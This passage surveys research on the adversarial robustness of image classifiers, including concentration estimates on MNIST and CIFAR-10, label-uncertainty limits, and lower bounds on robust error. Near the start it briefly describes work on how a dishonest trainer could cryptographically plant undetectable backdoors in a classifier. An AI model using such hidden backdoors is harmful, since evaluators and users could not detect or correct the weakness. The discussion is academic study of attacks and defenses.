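Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification. Their method depends on adding signatures to the data. A camera could sign its photographs with a trusted key, and the classifier could then reject any file altered afterwards. But the camera would also sign a photograph of the 3D-printed turtle that Athalye and colleagues made, and the classifier would still label it a rifle.

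*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest trainer could use cryptography to hide a weakness in a classifier so that the user has no efficient way to detect it. An evaluator's failure to find adversarial examples would then not show whether the trainer could produce them.

More recently, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied when a defense against efficient attackers exists at all. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, they let the attacker change an input by any amount, as long as the defender cannot tell the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones. They proved that every learnable classification task has either a defense or a single attack that fools every defender, provided that the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing power. The proof does not show which of the two a particular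 task has.

The result fails for some generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed such a task that has neither a defense nor a universal attack when the gap in computing power is just below quadratic. In that task, a defender who computes further after seeing the attacker's input can be safer than any fixed model. There is still no general theory, and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) poses the question of how to build one.

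## Measurements: how far the theorem applies to real images

The impossibility theorem limits robustness only if the data are concentrated, and the 2018 paper did not test whether photographs are. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this from a collection of images. They look for the error region that puts the fewest images at risk:

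R(p, b) = the smallest possible P(E_b) among all regions E with P(E) ≥ p

As before, E_b contains every input within the budget b of E. Any region can be the error region of some function, so R(p, b) is the lowest adversarial risk that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at least p can have. The intrinsic robustness of the data is 1 − R(p, b). Without the condition on p, the minimum would be zero for any data, because a perfect classifier has no error region. If photographs were as concentrated as the theorem requires, R would be close to 1 even for a small p and a small budget.

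### Searching for a robust error region

Researchers have only a sample of images, not the full distribution, and they cannot check every possible region. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one color value, so a region made of isolated training images would not seem to grow at all when expanded by that amount. But it would contain almost no new images, so researchers could learn nothing from it about the error rate on them.

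Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched only among simple shapes. They proved that a sample gives a reliable estimate if both the shapes and their expansions are simple enough. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, for which they had no such proof, the results on training and test images differed widely.

For l-infinity budgets, the error region is everything outside a set of T boxes. The search sorts the training images by distance to their 50th-nearest neighbor, groups the most densely packed ones into T clusters and covers each cluster with a box. It then adjusts how many images to cluster until the space outside the boxes contains at least the required share of the data. This is meant to put the errors where images are sparse. For l2 budgets, the error region is the inside of T balls centered on training images. The search adds one ball at a time, choosing the one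 whose expansion captures the fewest additional images.

As T grows, the smallest expansion among these shapes converges to the true R, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images. This condition is hard to meet with real datasets. With the 40 boxes used for CIFAR-10, T⁴ is 2.56 million, but the dataset has only 60,000 images. The proof also assumes that the search finds the best arrangement of boxes, and the search used here may not.

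Apart from sampling error, the estimates are upper limits on R, the lowest possible adversarial risk. The search considers only certain shapes of region and may not find the best of those, so a region with lower adversarial risk may exist.

### The first results

The table compares the regions found by Mahloujifar and colleagues to networks of similar ordinary accuracy. The l-infinity networks are from Mądry and colleagues, and the l2 network is from Schott and colleagues.

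| Data and budget | Region's share of images | Share after expansion | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

In the first row, the network seems close to the best possible, as Mahloujifar and colleagues said. In the other two, the network's error under attack is far above the estimate. AutoAttack's later result for the CIFAR-10 network, an error of 56.0%, makes that gap even larger. With a minimum error rate of 5% instead of 12.7%, the search found a CIFAR-10 region that grew from 5.9% to 18.1% of test images.

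Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems "should not cause us to lose hope" of finding more robust ones. The CIFAR-10 result supports this well. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too high, so a better search would widen the gap. The same reasoning undermines the MNIST result, because a small gap might mean only that the search missed better regions.

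### Half-spaces

The search had indeed missed better regions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with a single flat cut through the space of images and took everything on one side as the error region, as Gilmer and colleagues had done for MNIST.

They chose this shape because it is the best possible one for some Gaussian data. If the coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, then under l2 distance

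R(p, b) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + b )

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Prescott and colleagues proved that the same formula holds for l-infinity distance, with a cut that depends on only one coordinate. Flat cuts are also easy to measure. If the error region is the set where w · x ≤ t, the l-infinity distance to it from a point x outside is

( w · x − t ) / ‖w‖₁

The l1 length appears here for the same reason as in the gradient penalty for l-infinity attacks. A good cut therefore has a direction w along which the images vary a lot relative to the l1 length of w. The search takes candidate directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and adjusts each one by raising its entries to various powers.

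Prescott and colleagues tested both methods on Gaussian data, for which the true R is known, using 30,000 points with 784 coordinates and a budget of 1. For a minimum error rate of 5%, the true R is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37% and the box method gave 89.75%. For a minimum of 50%, the true R is 84.13%. The half-space method gave 84.18%, but the box method found no region whose expansion left out any of the data. The box method can therefore make data look far more concentrated than they are.

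The half-space estimates were much lower on images too. The table gives the estimated lowest adversarial risk under l-infinity budgets. The SVHN images are in color here, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing.

| Data | Budget | Minimum error rate | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
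| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The true value for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must lie between 5%, the minimum error rate, and about 6.3%. Concentration therefore forces at most about one extra percentage point of error, and the intrinsic robustness is at least about 93.7%. The MNIST network also no longer appears near-optimal, since its 10.7% error under attack is about six times the new estimate.

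Concentration therefore also explains almost none of the shortfall of gradient penalties on CIFAR-10. Finlay and Oberman's best penalized network misclassified 9.0% of clean images and 58.7% of attacked ones. Almost all of that difference must come from the network and how they trained it, or from some property of the task that concentration does not measure.

These estimates cover only small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that such measurements do not show how concentration changes when the same images are at a higher resolution.

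### Regions that no trained classifier would have

A robust error region may not belong to any classifier that a training method could produce. Building a classifier from such a region means giving every input outside it the true label and every input inside it a wrong one, which requires already knowing all the true labels. Both groups of researchers acknowledge this and do not address whether such a classifier could be learned.

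For example, the region might contain every photograph whose average brightness is above some threshold. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the average by at most 8/255, so only photographs just below the threshold are at risk. But real classifiers do not make mistakes in this pattern, which would require being wrong about every photograph above the threshold and right about all others, however blurred or ambiguous.

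Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that the problem lies in the definition, because R depends only on the images and not on their labels. They illustrate this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, where the true label changes halfway between them. The error region that expands least lies at the far end of one cluster, where the examples are easiest to classify.

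Suppose the clusters are centered at −2 and +2 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of the data lies above about 4.05. Expanded by a budget of 0.5, that region contains 3.0% of the data. A realistic classifier might instead put its boundary slightly off center, at 0.18, which also gives an error rate of 1%. Expanded by the same 0.5, that error region contains 7.5% of the data. The standard estimate uses the first region, although training is much more likely to produce the second.

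Zhang and Evans therefore require the error region to contain images that people find hard to label. They use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label)

If everyone agrees with the official label, the score is 0. If 60% say "cat" and 40% say "dog", the score is 0.8 when the official label is "cat" and 1.2 when it is "dog". More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

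Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, accepting only regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored labels. The best network at the time reached 66%. Of the 34 points it lost, ordinary errors account for about 8, concentration for about 2 and the label requirement for about 8, which leaves 16 unexplained.

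The 82% figure is more realistic but less certain. The new search uses a union of cubes instead of a flat cut and may miss better regions, so the true limit could be higher. The 0.17 threshold also comes from existing networks, and the limit would not apply to a future network whose mistakes fell on less ambiguous images.

A separate test supports the link between ambiguity and vulnerability. Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the rest. It would have risen to 60.7% if the network had failed on every removed image, so the network had failed on most of them.

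### From existence to a working classifier

Pal and colleagues built a robust classifier for data confined to small regions. They assume that the images of each class lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface within the space of all images. Their classifier represents a new image as a combination of a few training images, plus a small error, and predicts from the labels of those training images. They proved that the classifier uses the same training images and makes the same prediction for any altered image within a certain polyhedron around the original. This polyhedron can extend much farther in some directions than in others, so it can include changes too large for an ordinary l2 certificate.

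Pal and colleagues compared their method with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over copies of the image with added noise, on MNIST digits scaled to length 1. With changes of length 0.4, attacks reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing, while their classifier still recovered the correct digit for some images. The comparison favored their method because they restricted the attacks to the polyhedra in which its predictions provably stay the same. Other changes fooled their classifier but not the smoothed one. They acknowledge that real datasets may not have this flat structure, so the result does not give a robust classifier for photographs.

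Pal and colleagues also cite human vision as evidence against reading the impossibility theorem too strongly. People sometimes misread a badly written 5 as a 6, so their ordinary error rate is not zero. Even so, small changes to a picture rarely fool them.

A robust classifier can also exist and be impractical to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that if some classifier is robust to l-infinity changes of size δ, then

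37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ

examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at half that budget, where d is the number of values in each input and the brackets mean rounding up. The method is simply to copy the label of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 16/255, the formula gives more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ examples. Other methods may need far fewer, but the paper also proves that in certain settings the required number does grow exponentially with d.

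### Limits that depend on the labels

Another approach uses labels from the start and does not assume that the classifier makes ordinary mistakes. If two images from different classes are so close that an attacker could turn both into the same picture, no classifier can reliably get both right. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) records all such conflicts in a dataset and uses linear programming to find the lowest possible error.

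Conflicts among three or more images can also lower the best possible accuracy. Suppose three equally likely images belong to three different classes. If an attacker can make any two of them identical, but not all three, the best classifier guesses between the two classes that remain possible and is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best classifier is right only a third of the time.

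Dai and colleagues found a large gap between adversarially trained networks and this optimum, and the gap was much larger with many classes than with two. Their calculation is exact for a given set of images, but a finite set may contain few conflicts even if the full distribution has many. Prescott and colleagues note that an earlier two-class version gave a lower bound close to zero for l-infinity attacks.

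The full calculation can be very large. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) makes it more manageable by leaving out conflicts that involve many classes at once, and tests the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the theory to measures of error other than the share of wrong answers.

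Zhang and Sun (2024) derived a much stricter limit in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They calculated that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 2/255. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack. The limit is based on the Bayes error, which even the best classifier must make because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases this error because it spreads each image's label over its surroundings, so classes overlap more.

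This limit is probably too low. Zhang and Sun's derivation covers true robustness, whether or not anyone can prove it, but Finlay and Oberman's penalized network kept 81.5% accuracy against four attacks at 2/255. Both figures can be right only if all four attacks missed adversarial examples for about 14% of the images. More likely, Zhang and Sun could not estimate the distribution of CIFAR-10 images accurately. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and works poorly with thousands of dimensions.

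### When the attack changes the picture

Some of the remaining error at 8/255 comes from the test itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They extrapolated from the results and predicted that adversarial training would level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images.

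To find out why, they examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify these images. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different object. Such an image counts as an error in a standard test, but not under the error-region definition used in the impossibility theorem.

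Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy at 90.5%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. The sample was very small (three team members), and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so the estimate does not measure how well human vision resists attack. The network still leads RobustBench with 73.7% robust accuracy, which is about 8 points below the label-uncertainty limit, 17 below the human estimate and 20 below the half-space limit. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so the gap between them hardly changed.
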